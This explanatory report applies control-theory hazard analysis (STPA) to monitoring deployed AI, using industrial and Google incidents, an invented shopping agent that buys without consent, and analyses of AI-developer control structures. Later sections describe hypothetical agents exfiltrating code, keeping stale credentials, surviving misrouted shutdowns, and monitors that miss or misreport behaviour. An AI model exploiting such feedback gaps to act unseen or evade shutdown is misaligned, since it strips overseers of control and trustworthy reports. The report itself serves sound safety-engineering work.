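# Post-deployment monitoring of AI systems as feedback for safety control

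## What does it mean to treat AI safety as a control problem?

Post-deployment monitoring means continually collecting and reviewing information about an AI system in use. The system may be a public chatbot, a model that a bank has built into its services, or a coding assistant that an AI company uses internally to write software. The information comes from programs that scan the model's outputs, employees who read samples of them, customers who complain, and investigators who look into incidents.

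Gathering information improves safety only if someone receives it, works out from it what state the system is in, and has the means to act. Safety engineers describe this arrangement in terms taken from control theory, the branch of engineering behind thermostats and autopilots, and over recent decades they have applied those terms to whole organisations as well as to machines. In this view, an accident is a loss of control, in which a person, team or program that could have kept the system within safe limits acted wrongly, too late or not at all, often because it lacked information. Researchers in the field called AI control use the word more narrowly, for safeguards meant to keep an AI system from causing harm even if it is trying to deceive its overseers. Mylius (2025) points out this difference in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*.

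### The control loop

The basic unit is a loop with five parts. A controller is a person, team, organisation or program that makes decisions to keep something, called the controlled process, within safe limits. The controller sends control actions, which are instructions or constraints, and gets back feedback, which is information about how the process is doing. It uses this feedback to update its process model, which is what it currently believes about the state of the process, and bases its next decision on that model.

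In a chemical plant, an operator reads a pressure gauge (feedback), concludes that the reactor is close to its limit (process model) and opens a valve (control action). At an AI company, an engineer sees a jump in conversations flagged by an automated monitor, concludes that last night's update has made the model behave badly, and restores the previous version.

Controllers can act only on their process model, which in a person is a mental picture and in software is the set of stored values the program uses to decide. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson describes how this model can fail to match reality. It may be wrong from the start, because of poor training or a software flaw, or the feedback that updates it may be incorrect, missing or late. An operator who wrongly believes that a reactor is too cold will add heat, which is dangerous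 even if the valve works and the operator carefully follows the procedure.

In safety engineering, an unsafe control action is one that, in its context, leads to a hazard. A hazard is a system state that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions. Doing nothing can be an unsafe control action, as can taking the right action at the wrong time, continuing it for too long, or stopping it too soon.

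Better feedback does not fix every such case. A controller with an accurate picture may still follow a bad decision rule, and a correct instruction may never take effect. In their handbook on hazard analysis, Leveson and Thomas (2018) warn against confusing control with obedience, because an arrow on a diagram from controller to process shows only that a way of sending the instruction exists. The same warning applies when the process is an AI agent.

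### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Leveson built a general model of accidents on this loop and called it STAMP, for System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes. The older view, which still underlies most safety engineering, is that an accident is a chain of failures. For example, moisture gets into a tank, the metal corrodes, the weakened wall gives way under pressure, and fragments injure someone nearby. Engineers with this view try to make each part more reliable or to put barriers between links in the chain. They also estimate a probability for each link and combine these into a probability for the whole accident, which requires them to treat the failures as random events that each depend only on the one before.

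That works tolerably for pumps and valves. Software, however, causes accidents by doing what its programmers wrote in situations where that is unsafe, not by wearing out or stopping at random. People's mistakes aren't random either, because they depend on what those people have seen and been taught. In STAMP, therefore, safety means enforcing constraints on how the whole system behaves, such as a maximum pressure in a reactor. A constraint can be violated because a part breaks or because parts that all work as intended interact badly. Leveson therefore measures risk by how well the controls enforce the constraints, rather than by the traditional combination of a failure's likelihood and severity.

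Her main example is an accident at a Shell chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, on the evening of 3 June 2014. Two explosions and a fire injured two employees and threw debris 800 metres, according to the Dutch Safety Board's *Explosions MSPO2 Shell Moerdijk*. The plant had stopped for maintenance so that staff could replace the catalyst, a bed of pellets that speeds up the reaction inside the reactor. To restart the plant, the operators had to warm the reactor by circulating a liquid, ethylbenzene, over the new pellets. Everyone involved believed that ethylbenzene did not react with the catalyst, but that evening it did. The heat from this reaction drove further reactions that released gas, and the pressure rose until the reactor burst.

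The belief once had evidence behind it. *Explosions at Shell Moerdijk*, by the Dutch engineers' society KIVI, traces it to a 1977 test, at 130°C, of the catalyst then in use. The catalyst changed over the years, and Leveson writes in her 2026 account that nobody tested it again. Her longer *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident* (2017) gives a more complicated history. Testers examined a new catalyst in 1999 and 2000, but they concentrated on normal production and did not consider start-up conditions. In 2011 the manufacturer changed its production process, and the pellets then contained considerably more of certain chromium compounds. The manufacturer listed the new composition in a safety information sheet without pointing out the change, and Shell's safety engineers did not notice it. When staff at Moerdijk screened the catalyst for risks in 2014, they assumed it had the same properties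 as the old one and did no laboratory tests.

The operators had too little information about the reactor. It had too few temperature sensors to reveal the hot spots forming among the pellets, and the operators' screens showed temperatures but not how fast they were rising. The plant's designers had specified a heating rate of 30°C per hour, but nobody had put that figure in the work instructions, and the operators and an engineer settled on 50°C. At about 21:30 the panel operator judged that the reactor was warming too slowly and added heat, after which the temperature rose faster than even the agreed rate. Alarms sounded repeatedly, but the operators had seen alarms and unsteady pressure during earlier restarts and thought they were normal. At 22:16 an automatic device closed the gas outlet, as designed, to keep liquid out of the flare, which burns off waste gas. Closing the outlet trapped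 the gas. The alarm for excessive reactor temperature sounded 23 seconds before the first explosion.

Leveson concludes that no physical safeguard failed until the vessels gave way. However, the control software issued a reset after the first high-level alert of the evening but not after the second, so the gas outlet stayed shut. The Safety Board could not establish why there was no second reset. A software error may have contributed.

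Leveson also worked from the Safety Board's report, without inside knowledge of Shell, and the Board had collected the facts without using STAMP. Her claim that every accident results from inadequate control is closer to a definition than to a finding, since no accident could count against it. The model is useful because it helps investigators ask better questions. An investigator looking for a broken part at Moerdijk would have found very little, and might have stopped at the operator who turned up the heat. An investigator who asks what the operator believed, and what information could have corrected that belief, finds that the heating rate was not displayed, and then that nobody at Shell had grasped the significance of the information sheet.

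### The controllers around an AI model

The older methods fit AI badly because, as Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) note in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, they have worked best on systems that behave predictably and do not learn or develop new capabilities. The paper also observes that an AI system can be both a controlled process and a controller. For example, a coding agent is controlled by the engineer who gives it tasks, and it controls the code it edits. The agent may do exactly what its developers trained it to do and still cause a hazard in combination with everything around it. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether the STAMP/STPA approach would work for AI far more capable than today's.

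Around any deployed model stand layers of controllers, each directing the layer below and relying on reports from it. A map of all of them, with their control actions and their feedback, is a control structure. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, reconstructed one for a generic AI developer from public documents. They count fifteen controllers inside the company alone. Five are AI systems, such as a monitor that reads the sessions of coding agents. Four are pieces of infrastructure, such as the sandbox that limits what an agent can touch. The other six are human roles, from the employee who reviews code to the executive responsible for safety. Carlucci and colleagues draw their boundary at the edge of the company, which leaves out deployers (organisations that use an AI system in their own products or work) and regulators.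 With those added and the inner layers grouped together, the structure looks roughly like this:

| Controller | Typical control actions | Feedback needed |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | Train and change the model, set its permissions, accept or reject its work | Test results, logs, error reports |
| Safety team | Set alert thresholds, investigate, stop a running model | Flagged cases, concerns raised by staff |
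| Executives | Authorise, delay or narrow a release | Risk reports, incident summaries, evidence that safeguards still work |
| Deployers | Choose the uses, restrict access, switch a feature off | Complaints, results in their own work, notice of changes to the model |
| Regulators | Set rules, demand information, order corrections | Incident reports, audits, published safety documents |

Most of these controllers never work directly with the model. An executive who approves a release relies on summaries that other people wrote from other people's observations, and a regulator is even further removed. A gap low in the structure can therefore mislead everyone above it, however conscientious they are. Controllers at these levels don't have to give orders, since Leveson also counts company policy and shared values as controls if they actually constrain what people do. Each layer needs a clear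 responsibility and the authority to carry it out.

Leveson divides a safety control structure into two parts, one for developing a system and one for operating it, and the division carries over to AI. In development, the controlled process is the making of the model. Engineers choose training data, adjust the model and its safeguards, and decide whether it is ready, and their feedback comes mainly from tests. In operation, the controlled process is the model in use. Control actions include rolling back a version, withdrawing a permission or suspending an account, and the feedback comes from monitoring.

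Developers must tell operators which assumptions about the system's use the safety analysis rests on, and operators must report how the system actually performs. At Shell, the feedback from operation failed. Before the accident, a plant of the same design in Nanhai, China, had a runaway reaction in which the temperature rose many hundreds of degrees above earlier estimates, but nobody reconsidered the estimates or the safety devices based on them in response.

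The two halves overlap more at an AI company than in a chemical plant. When the company uses its own model to write software, that software may include the code that trains the next model or monitors the current one. Carlucci and colleagues regard losing human control over the company's own code and infrastructure as the loss most distinctive of internal use, because it can happen gradually, without a dramatic failure that someone would notice.

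### Monitoring and testing before release

Testing before release also provides feedback, which testers use to judge whether a model is fit for release under the conditions they expect. They choose the inputs, often know what a correct answer looks like, and can try dangerous requests without exposing anyone to the result. People who monitor a deployed model see inputs that no tester chose, usually with no answer key, and have to judge whether the expected conditions still hold and whether somebody should step in. A developer who relied on monitoring alone would be testing the model on the public, whereas testing before release can reveal a problem before it reaches anyone.

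A test result holds only for a particular model, with particular safeguards, in the uses and settings that the testers had in mind. The uses of a general-purpose model are hard to foresee. Testers may examine it as a conversational assistant, for example, and a deployer may then connect it to a program that sends emails or moves money. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) explain that what a model can do depends on the context, the wording of requests, the tools connected to it and the other systems that act on its output. They describe existing methods for anticipating misuse as immature and add that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

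Carlucci and colleagues point out that when a company upgrades its model, the model's behaviour changes immediately, but the monitors around it remain tuned to the old model. This mismatch is a hazard even if the new model passed its tests and the monitors had worked well for a year. Carlucci and colleagues derived this from public documents and have not confirmed that it happens at any company, though their argument assumes only that the model and its monitors change at different times.

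The way people use a system changes even when the system does not. Leveson and Thomas observe that users start to behave differently, find new uses for a system, and operate it in changed surroundings. A good safety record can make this worse. After a period with few or no losses, people lower their estimate of the risk, and under pressure they begin to break their own rules, believing that safety will not suffer. An engineer who has approved an agent's code every day for six months without incident may well read the next batch less closely. Testing the agent before deployment could not have measured this change in the engineer, because it happened later.

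Developers should test again whenever something changes, and companies in hazardous industries have procedures for this, known as management of change. Moerdijk shows that such procedures are not always enough. Shell had one, and it also had the tests of 1999 and 2000, but those tests missed the danger because they left out start-up conditions. Someone also has to know that something relevant has changed before anyone can order a new test, and in 2011 nobody at Shell knew. A manufacturer at least issues an information sheet, but users who drift into a new way of working with an AI system don't notify anyone, so the developer or deployer can learn of the change only by watching the system in use. Their monitoring needs to provide a leading indicator, a signal available before harm occurs that an assumption behind the safety design no longer holds. For Moerdijk, Leveson suggests a check for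 changes in the catalyst.

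## How does hazard analysis show that feedback is missing?

Leveson could suggest a check on the catalyst because the accident at Moerdijk had already happened. Before an accident, engineers have to work out which of the many possible measurements a controller will need. They do this by hazard analysis, a structured search for the ways a system could cause harm. Leveson and John Thomas, also of MIT, developed a form of hazard analysis based on STAMP, called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA).

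STPA has four steps and requires little more than paper, a description of the system and access to people who know it well. Analysts can apply it before the system is built, when changes are easier to make, or to a system already in use. *STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025) dates its first use at Google to 2020. *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice* (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, 2026) teaches the method using a decision that AI developers also face, whether to roll back a service (withdraw a new version and restore the previous one).

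### From losses to unsafe control actions

Analysts first list the losses that the organisation refuses to accept, in general terms and without naming causes. For an online service, Thomas, Klein and Holthaus list loss of revenue, brand trust and legal compliance, as well as injury or death. The analysts then identify hazards, such as a service that customers cannot reach or one that delivers out-of-date data, and derive two constraints from each. For the unreachable service, the constraints are that customers must be able to reach it and that incident responders must be told if they cannot. The second constraint already requires feedback, though the analysts have not yet specified who will supply it or how fast.

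In the second step, they draw the control structure. Software engineers usually diagram how data moves between programs, but such diagrams do not distinguish instructions from reports or show which program controls which. In *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, Holthaus gives an example with 33 boxes, which is simple by Google's standards, and remarks that it is hard to know where to start looking for faults. A typical control structure for a Google system has 10 to 15 boxes. In one with only four, the analysts immediately noticed that a controller was getting no feedback from another part of the system, and so lacked the information it needed to make decisions.

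Holthaus reports that this happens often when Google introduces STPA to a new team. Most software developers design the control path carefully and spend less time, if any, on the feedback path. Teams therefore find some missing feedback as soon as someone draws the arrows, before the analysis itself begins.

The third step is to go through every control action in the drawing and ask when it would be unsafe. There are four types of unsafe control action, shown here for a rollback:

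| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give the action | The engineer does not roll back when the current version is corrupting data |
| The controller gives the action and it causes a hazard | The engineer rolls back to a version that has a security flaw |
| The controller gives it too early, too late or out of order | The engineer rolls back too late after the current version starts to return errors |
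| The controller stops it too soon or continues it for too long | The engineer halts the rollback while part of the service still runs the faulty version |

Every entry names a controller, an action and a context, and the analysts note beside it which hazard it leads to. The context is essential because it determines whether an action such as a rollback is safe. For actions that come too late, the template that Thomas and his co-authors use also has a blank for the number of seconds, so the analysts have to decide how late is too late. Any limit on feedback delay must be based on that number.

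### Four classes of loss scenario

An unsafe control action is a statement of what goes wrong, without the reason. Finding the reasons is the fourth step, and beginners tend to get stuck there. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, gives this as one motive for a more formal procedure, in which he sorts loss scenarios by the part of the control loop where the trouble lies. Take the engineer who does not roll back a version that is harming customers:

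1. The engineer receives correct feedback about the harm and still does not act. Perhaps no customer has complained, so the errors look harmless, or two teams share the on-call duty and each expects the other to respond.
2. The version is harming customers, but the feedback that the engineer receives does not adequately show it.
3. The engineer orders the rollback and the order never reaches the service, for instance because a freeze on all changes is in force.
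4. The order reaches the service, which fails to return to the old version, perhaps because that version needs a database that no longer exists.

Monitoring requirements come mainly from the second class. If the feedback does not show the harm, the engineer has no reason to use a better decision rule or a faster rollback tool. Thomas and his co-authors list the usual causes from past projects. The design may omit the feedback, or the feedback may arrive late, incomplete, wrong, in conflict with other information, in a form the controller cannot use, or in such quantity that the controller cannot pick out what matters.

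For the rollback, Google's engineers describe several specific ways feedback could be missing. There may be no alert for this kind of error, the alert may go to the wrong group, or it may be lost among many other alerts. The monitor may also send artificial customer requests and check the replies, while the fault affects a path that those requests never take. Each problem needs a different repair, so analysts need this level of detail to write a requirement more useful than "improve monitoring."

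The remaining classes can reveal smaller needs for feedback. For example, a controller also needs to know whether its last action took effect. Klein and colleagues describe an engineer who orders a rollback without permission to make one. The release system reports the refusal on a screen that the engineer does not check.

Google had a serious failure of feedback in 2021, which its engineers recount in *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, an article from the computing association USENIX. A program automatically reduced the computing resources reserved for services that weren't using their full allowance. It received a figure for one critical service that was far too low, and calculated a new allowance well below what the service needed. The system held the reduction for several weeks so that someone could step in, but it didn't notify anyone. The reduction then took effect and caused a significant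 outage. Holthaus, describing what looks like the same event, says that the wait was 30 days and that no engineer was watching the indicators of what was coming.

The engineers had focused much more on how the program adjusted allowances than on the usage figure it relied on. Their safeguard, the waiting period, was useless without a message to a person. As they ran STPA on more systems, they also found that the feedback path was often less well understood than the control path.

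Thomas also wanted a way to check an analysis for gaps, and his classes partly provide it. If a controller fails to give a needed action, the feedback was either adequate or inadequate. If it gives the action, the process either did not receive it or received it and did not respond. These four classes cover every case, but only for the control actions in the diagram. If the analysts forget a controller, they will never ask about its actions, and they have no rule for deciding when they have thought of every context. Nobody can therefore prove that an STPA is complete, and Klein and colleagues overstate the result when they call it a comprehensive list of all the ways a system can have a loss. Mylius suggests using reports of real incidents to confirm or challenge the causal paths that the analysts identified, so monitoring can correct the analysis that produced it.

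### An invented example: the shopping agent

This example and its figures are invented. An online shop runs an AI agent that searches for products, discusses them with the user and places orders. The agent should buy only after the user agrees, and it has to judge from the conversation whether they have. In 1 of every 100,000 sessions, the current version mistakes a remark like "that looks good" for an order. The shop has 100,000 sessions a day, so it sees about one unauthorised purchase a day, refunds the money and considers this tolerable. Then it releases a new version to all users at once, and the rate rises to 1 in 10,000 sessions, or about ten unauthorised purchases a day.

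Most of these users notice the charge on a card statement and dispute it, and the dispute reaches the shop's payments team about 30 days after the purchase. The payments team can refund the money but can't control the agent. A separate agent team can suspend purchasing while leaving the agent able to search and advise. That team sees error rates, response times and sales, which all look normal. By the time the first dispute about the new version arrives, the agent has made about 300 unauthorised purchases, 270 more than the old version would have made. The disputes never go to the agent team, so the unauthorised purchases continue.

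An analyst following the four steps would start with the losses: users lose money they did not agree to spend, and the shop loses their trust. The hazard is that purchasing is switched on for a version that buys without consent in more than the accepted 1 in 100,000 sessions. In the control structure, the agent team can suspend purchasing, which is the control action that matters here, but no arrow carries information about consent back to the team.

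The central unsafe control action is that the agent team does not suspend purchasing while the new version exceeds the accepted rate. For the other types of unsafe control action, the analyst considers whether the team might suspend a version that was behaving well, suspend the bad one only after a month, or switch purchasing back on before anyone had checked the repair.

For the failure to suspend purchasing, the analyst looks for loss scenarios in each of Thomas's classes. The agent team might receive the complaints and attribute them to forgetful customers (class 1). It might order the suspension without having permission to do so (class 3), or the agent might accept the order but still complete purchases waiting in a queue (class 4). These are all worth checking, but the class 2 scenario describes how the shop works today. In that scenario, the new version is buying without consent, and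 the agent team does not suspend purchasing because nothing it receives indicates this.

Two separate faults cause that scenario. Card disputes go to the payments team instead of the agent team, and they arrive after a 30-day delay. Forwarding them to the agent team would not remove the delay, and speeding them up would only inform the payments team sooner.

To say how fast the feedback must be, the analyst has to ask how much harm the shop will accept. Suppose the managers decide that a bad version may cause at most 30 unauthorised purchases beyond the usual number. The new version adds nine a day, which leaves a little over three days between its release and the suspension. If the agent team needs one day to investigate and act, the alert must arrive within two days. Card disputes cannot meet that limit however the shop routes them, so it needs a new signal:

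| Part of the requirement | For the shopping agent |
|---|---|
| Signal | Purchases that users report as not agreed, counted separately for each version of the agent |
| Source | An "I did not order this" button on the receipt that the shop sends after every purchase |
| Recipient | The engineer on call in the agent team, who may suspend purchasing without further approval |
| Maximum delay | Two days from the release of a version to the alert |
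| Threshold | Five reports within 24 hours |
| Test | Once a month, staff press the button on five test purchases in each app that shows it, and time the alert's arrival on the engineer's screen |

The shop's order system sends the receipt, so the signal does not depend on the agent's own record of whether the user agreed. The threshold of five reports lies between the one a day that the old version would produce and the ten from the new one, if every affected user presses the button. Many will not, so the shop would have to lower the threshold or add a second signal, such as a daily sample of conversations that staff read. The test covers the whole monitoring channel because the channel can fail even when every part of it works, for example when the alert goes to an engineer who has left the team.

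An analyst who considered every unauthorised purchase unacceptable would have written a stricter hazard and might have required a confirmation button before any payment instead of a monitor. That may well be better for this shop, though the shop would still need feedback on whether users read what they confirm. Carlucci and colleagues admit that different analysts working from the same sources would plausibly produce different control structures and hazards. They regard this as normal for qualitative methods, which allow such judgements to be audited but do not eliminate them.

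That defence is reasonable, provided somebody with authority reads the document. A manager who reads the shop's analysis can find the line that accepts one unauthorised purchase a day and object to it. Otherwise, the assumption might have stayed in an engineer's head. Mylius answers the charge of subjectivity differently, arguing that a qualitative assessment based on expert judgement may be the most appropriate one available, because data on the risks of the most advanced AI are sparse and quantitative methods can break down for events without precedent. This is a good reason not to insist on numbers, but two analysts may still disagree.

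### Does STPA find more than other methods?

Leveson and Thomas write in their handbook that in every comparison with the older methods, STPA found all the scenarios those methods did and many more, at much lower cost. For evidence they refer readers to presentations at MIT's own workshops on the method. Leveson is more careful in her 2026 paper, at least about the process industry. She writes that very few scientific comparisons exist with HAZOP, the hazard and operability study common in chemical engineering, and that the published ones have weaknesses, since the systems are often very simple and the people applying STPA are often new to it and do it badly.

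In a HAZOP, a team of specialists goes through a plant's design and asks what each deviation from normal operation, such as "no flow" in a pipe, would cause. The comparison that Leveson considers the best is a 2022 study in which Kamran Jamal and co-authors examined the part of a fertiliser plant that removes carbon dioxide from the process gas. An experienced HAZOP team had analysed this part before the plant went into operation and produced 436 actions, most of them concerning alarms, automatic cut-outs and procedures. Independent reviewers checked the results for omissions. The plant later had a hydrogen fire. None of the 436 actions covered one contributing flaw, which was that the design did not require the seal gas supply valve to be shut when the methanator, a reactor that removes the last carbon oxides from the gas, tripped.

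A second team then applied STPA to the same system, using only design information from before the plant started up and without knowing about the fire. This team was less than half the size of the HAZOP team, took less than half the time and knew the plant less well, though it could ask people who knew it better. According to Leveson, only the STPA results anticipated the causes and corrective actions that the operators discovered after the incident.

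Both teams found ordinary physical problems, such as a blocked valve. The STPA team also found problems that the HAZOP team had not adequately considered. Many of these concerned information and control: controllers lacked feedback they needed for safe decisions, the automation lacked necessary logic, different controllers could issue conflicting commands, and nobody had checked assumptions about what operators would do. Such faults can exist in a plant where every part works, and STAMP leads analysts to look for them.

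The result is encouraging, but the test favored STPA. The HAZOP had already missed the flaw when the second team began, so on the most striking measure, finding that flaw, STPA could do no worse. A fairer trial would use randomly chosen plants, including some whose accidents the HAZOP team had foreseen. Leveson also doesn't report how many hazards the HAZOP team found that the STPA team missed. The study covers only one system, and Thomas appears to have co-written it. Still, it shows that a long, well-reviewed list of actions can omit a serious flaw, and that a small team using STPA can find one without knowing beforehand that it exists.

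Google's evidence, by contrast, comes from a pilot study that did not compare two methods side by side. Mylius, citing a 2021 account by Falzone and Thomas, reports that two engineers working part-time for five months found defects whose discovery at the design stage would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That estimate is uncertain because it was made afterwards by people who had run the analysis. Two good engineers with five months to search might also have found some of those defects whatever method they used.

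A later case at Google is more persuasive, because anyone can check the flaw by following the logic. Google Maps receives successive lists of closed roads from an outside supplier. Klein and colleagues explain that a program compared each new list with the previous one and passed on only the differences. Suppose 25th Street first appears on the second list, and the instruction to close it on the map gets lost. When the third list arrives, 25th Street is on both, so the program finds no difference and never sends the instruction again, and drivers continue to see the road as open.

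Every component did what its designers intended. In the program's process model, the map matched the last list, and the program received no feedback from the map that could have corrected this. The engineers caught the flaw before release, in a design that their colleagues had already approved. By their account, the analysis took 26 engineer-hours, and Thomas and colleagues count seven critical design flaws that it found.

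### The cost of doing it well

Those 26 hours are evidence against the complaint that STPA takes too much work for a fast-moving company, at least when a team that already knows the method analyses a single system. *STPA for Program Management* (2025) describes another small analysis, of a programme that selects training material on generative AI. Two facilitators and the programme's owner met for about an hour a week over four months, which came to about 50 hours of work in total. They called the result accurate but not exhaustive. USENIX's article on Google puts the effort at engineer-weeks for each of the company's most complex systems.

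Mylius adds that analysts can start from the loss that worries an organisation most and examine only the unsafe control actions that lead to it. They still need a detailed control structure, but they can reuse much of it for the next product. Mylius also expects language models to do part of the work, because STPA breaks it into small tasks that a human can trace and check.

Learning to do STPA takes more effort than carrying it out. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, says proper training takes about 40 hours of hands-on instruction, after which participants must meet 25 criteria to receive a certificate. Holthaus reports that at Google, about half of those registered for the first three-day workshop turned up, and most attendees did not go on to analyse their own systems. An AI company that wanted to adopt STPA would probably find the engineer-hours easily enough but have more trouble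 finding someone to lead the work.

*Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (Thomas and Young, 2026) shows what happens without such a person. It audits a multi-year, government-funded effort to apply STPA to an important information system. The engineers were talented, but the results were disappointing. The team used the vocabulary of STPA but left out most of the required activities. Thomas and Young scored the work from 0 to 3 on each of 70 items taken from SAE J3307, an industry standard for what an STPA must contain. Fifty-seven items scored 0, meaning that the team had not addressed them at all. Ten scored 1, one scored 2, none scored 3, and two did not apply.

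The auditors note in the team's defence that the standard appeared only in March 2025. They blame the lack of an experienced facilitator, formal training and a plan for reviewing the work. Since the audit covers a single, already troubled project, it cannot show how common such failures are, although Leveson's complaint about the published comparisons suggests that they are not rare. It is also awkward that a co-developer of STPA concluded that its users were at fault, because if every bad result is blamed on poor execution, no result can count against the method. Only comparisons between well-trained teams, which Leveson calls for, could show whether the method itself is at fault.

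As a contrast, Thomas and Young cite the US Air Force, which gave its people a short course and a facilitator, reviewed their work regularly, and completed an STPA in one or two weeks, before the flight test of an aircraft flown by AI. They also advise analysts to present the most relevant findings to the people who can act on them, rather than rely on long spreadsheets alone. A feedback requirement is of little use if the engineers who could build the monitoring channel never see it.

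## What missing feedback has been found at AI companies?

Since 2024, researchers have published several hazard analyses of AI systems, and each identifies controllers that would lack information they need. None examines a leading AI developer from the inside. Most of the researchers modeled a company from its public documents, or from a scenario in another paper, and looked for gaps in the model. The company may have the same gap, or it may not have published how it works.

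### Actions that nobody confirms

Mylius applied STPA to a scenario that Tomek Korbak and co-authors published in 2025. In the scenario, an AI company uses an agent, an AI system that plans and carries out tasks on its own, to run experiments involving secret code. The agent can change files in the company's code repository and browse the web, and the company does not know how much to trust it. Mylius took the first hazard from a list of 18, that the agent sends sensitive data outside the company. Mylius then worked through four unsafe control actions, chosen to show a range of causes, without claiming that they are the most important.

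One of them concerns a memory reset. Between tasks, the scaffold, a program that passes requests and results between the agent and its safeguards, triggers a wipe of the agent's memory. In Mylius's loss scenario, a bug stops the wipe from finishing. The scaffold's process model treats a reset as erasing everything, and no mechanism checks whether it did, so the scaffold sends the agent the next task. The agent then carries knowledge from one task into another, which the reset is meant to prevent.

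Mylius also blames inadequate testing of the reset function. Better testing might have caught this bug, but only a check after each reset would reveal a fault that appeared later, such as when engineers changed how the agent stores its notes. A simple requirement would be that a separate program looks for anything left over from the previous task after every reset, and that the scaffold assigns no new work until the program finds nothing.

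In another of Mylius's scenarios, the feedback arrives but the controller still acts too late. The staff who run the safeguards detect an attempt to send code out of the company, but they delay shutting the agent down because it is doing urgent research. Commercial pressure and weak authority explain part of the delay. Mylius also identifies a flaw in the staff's process model, which is their belief that they can safely let the agent finish if they watch it more closely. To check that belief, they would need to know how quickly closer watching would catch a second attempt and whether they could stop it in time, and a faster alarm for the first attempt would not provide that information.

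Mylius says more generally that an unsafe control action may reveal missing feedback that ongoing monitoring could supply. The paper makes similar links to safeguard evaluations and outside scrutiny. Meeting a feedback requirement therefore doesn't always require another monitor on the model. The check after a reset, for example, tests a safeguard.

Carlucci and colleagues describe related faults in their analysis of a generic AI developer. An engineer withdraws a permission, but the agent still holds a credential issued before the change, so it keeps access that the written policy no longer allows. Or someone orders a shutdown, but the order goes to the wrong copy of the agent. In both cases, the person who gave the order has reason to think it worked unless they receive feedback from the agent's side.

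These cases are hypothetical, but at least one gap of the same kind is documented. Carlucci and colleagues quote Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on its Claude Mythos Preview model. The company wrote that it had not evaluated how well its post-incident investigations catch the behaviour of misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. Anthropic could therefore have investigated an incident and applied a remedy without knowing how much confidence the result deserved. This is better evidence than a gap in an outsider's diagram because the company reported it about itself.

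### Decisions with no published feedback channel

STPA works best when analysts know how the system is organised, which outsiders usually do not. Carlucci and colleagues therefore began with a related method, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), from C. H. Fleming's 2015 MIT thesis. Engineers use STECA early in a project, when they have only a concept of operations. This document states who will control the system, what they may do and what information they will receive. The analyst checks whether every control loop in the document has all its parts, whether someone is responsible for each safety task, and whether controllers coordinate where their work overlaps.

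No leading developer publishes a concept of operations. Carlucci and colleagues wrote one for a generic developer by combining the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with risk reports, descriptions of particular models and the laws in force in California and the European Union. If these sources did not mention a part of a loop, the researchers recorded it as absent, unless the practice was so common in the industry that nobody would take the omission to mean it was missing. They then compared the resulting requirements with other evidence, such as operational research and whistleblowers' accounts, and judged each one met, violated or unknown. Outsiders could check the unknown requirements only after a developer disclosed the relevant information.

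The first pass produced 21 control relationships and about 50 findings of incompleteness or inconsistency. Many of the relationships are complete. For example, a human reviewer approves or rejects changes to the company's code, and the feedback is the change itself, with comments from an AI reviewer and, for security-related code, test results. In five relationships, however, the feedback column reads "absent":

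| Decision | Who makes it, according to public documents | Feedback it might need |
|---|---|---|
| Set and update what the model may access | Not named | Permissions added since the last review, and whether the model used them |
| Assess catastrophic risk from internal use and write the quarterly summaries that California requires | Not named | Incidents, near misses and known gaps in monitoring |
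| Pause, restrict or reroute use of a model when confidence in it falls | Not named | Evidence that a safeguard has stopped working |
| Permit or restrict more capable models, more intensive training or wider deployment | Executive responsible for safety | Results from models already in use |
| Allow temporary internal use before a full audit is complete | Executive responsible for safety | Problems that appear during the temporary use |

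Carlucci and colleagues do not specify what information should fill these gaps, so the examples in the last column are only suggestions. All five decisions are high in the control structure. The public documents describe the lower levels, including monitors, code review and sandboxes, in much more detail. The findings about those levels mostly concern whether a loop is fast enough or has enough staff, not whether it exists.

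Even at the lower levels, the documents name four mechanisms that enforce rules on access, commands, code changes and sandboxes, but not who writes and updates the rules. Code reviewers look at one change at a time. If managers granted an agent one extra permission each month, each for a good reason, no published feedback loop would show anyone what the permissions together allowed after a year.

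Some of the feedback channels are incomplete. The generic developer monitors records of past agent sessions, but the documents do not specify who receives the results. Employees can report worrying behaviour by a model, but the documents describe no way for them to learn what came of the report. An employee who never hears back cannot judge whether the problem persists or whether it is worth reporting another.

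Carlucci and colleagues particularly emphasize what they call an asymmetry in authority. The public documents name an executive who can expand deployment by allowing a model into internal use before a full audit. They also mention that a model can be paused or restricted, but do not say who can do it.

Their own table weakens this contrast. The same executive takes the company's scaling decisions, which the table defines as decisions to "authorise or restrict" several things, including the scope of deployment. The finding still holds in a narrower form, because the documents do not name the person who would pull back a model already in use if monitoring gave reason to doubt it. An engineer designing an alert for that situation would not know from them where to send it.

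### Nine faults in the feedback itself

Feedback can also mislead even when there is a channel for it. Carlucci and colleagues ran an STPA on a smaller control structure, in which safety staff and a software engineer oversee a coding agent that changes the company's code. They derived 22 unsafe control actions from an initial seven control actions. A language model then proposed about 250 loss scenarios, which were checked, and a second instance of the model grouped them into general types. The published list sorts 35 types into Thomas's four classes, and nine are in the class for inadequate feedback. The examples below are invented.

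| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing or delayed on the way | A monitor flags a session at 2 p.m., and the flag waits in a queue until the next morning |
| Misleading | A test program crashes before running any tests but still reports "passed" |
| From the wrong source or context | A team relies on a low error rate that another team measured on much simpler tasks |
| Measuring the wrong thing | The team treats the share of changes that pass functional tests as evidence that the code is secure |
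| Misclassified by an automated monitor | The agent starts work in a new programming language, and the monitor flags routine commands but overlooks an accidental deletion |
| Buried | One warning about a deleted backup appears among 4,000 routine messages |
| Not shown in the normal view | The agent still has write access to a customer database, but only a settings page shows it |
| Stale | The dashboard shows the permissions the agent had on Monday, and somebody extended them on Tuesday |
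| Ambiguous or partial | The agent has been silent for ten minutes, and the engineer assumes it is stuck and sends new instructions while it is still working |

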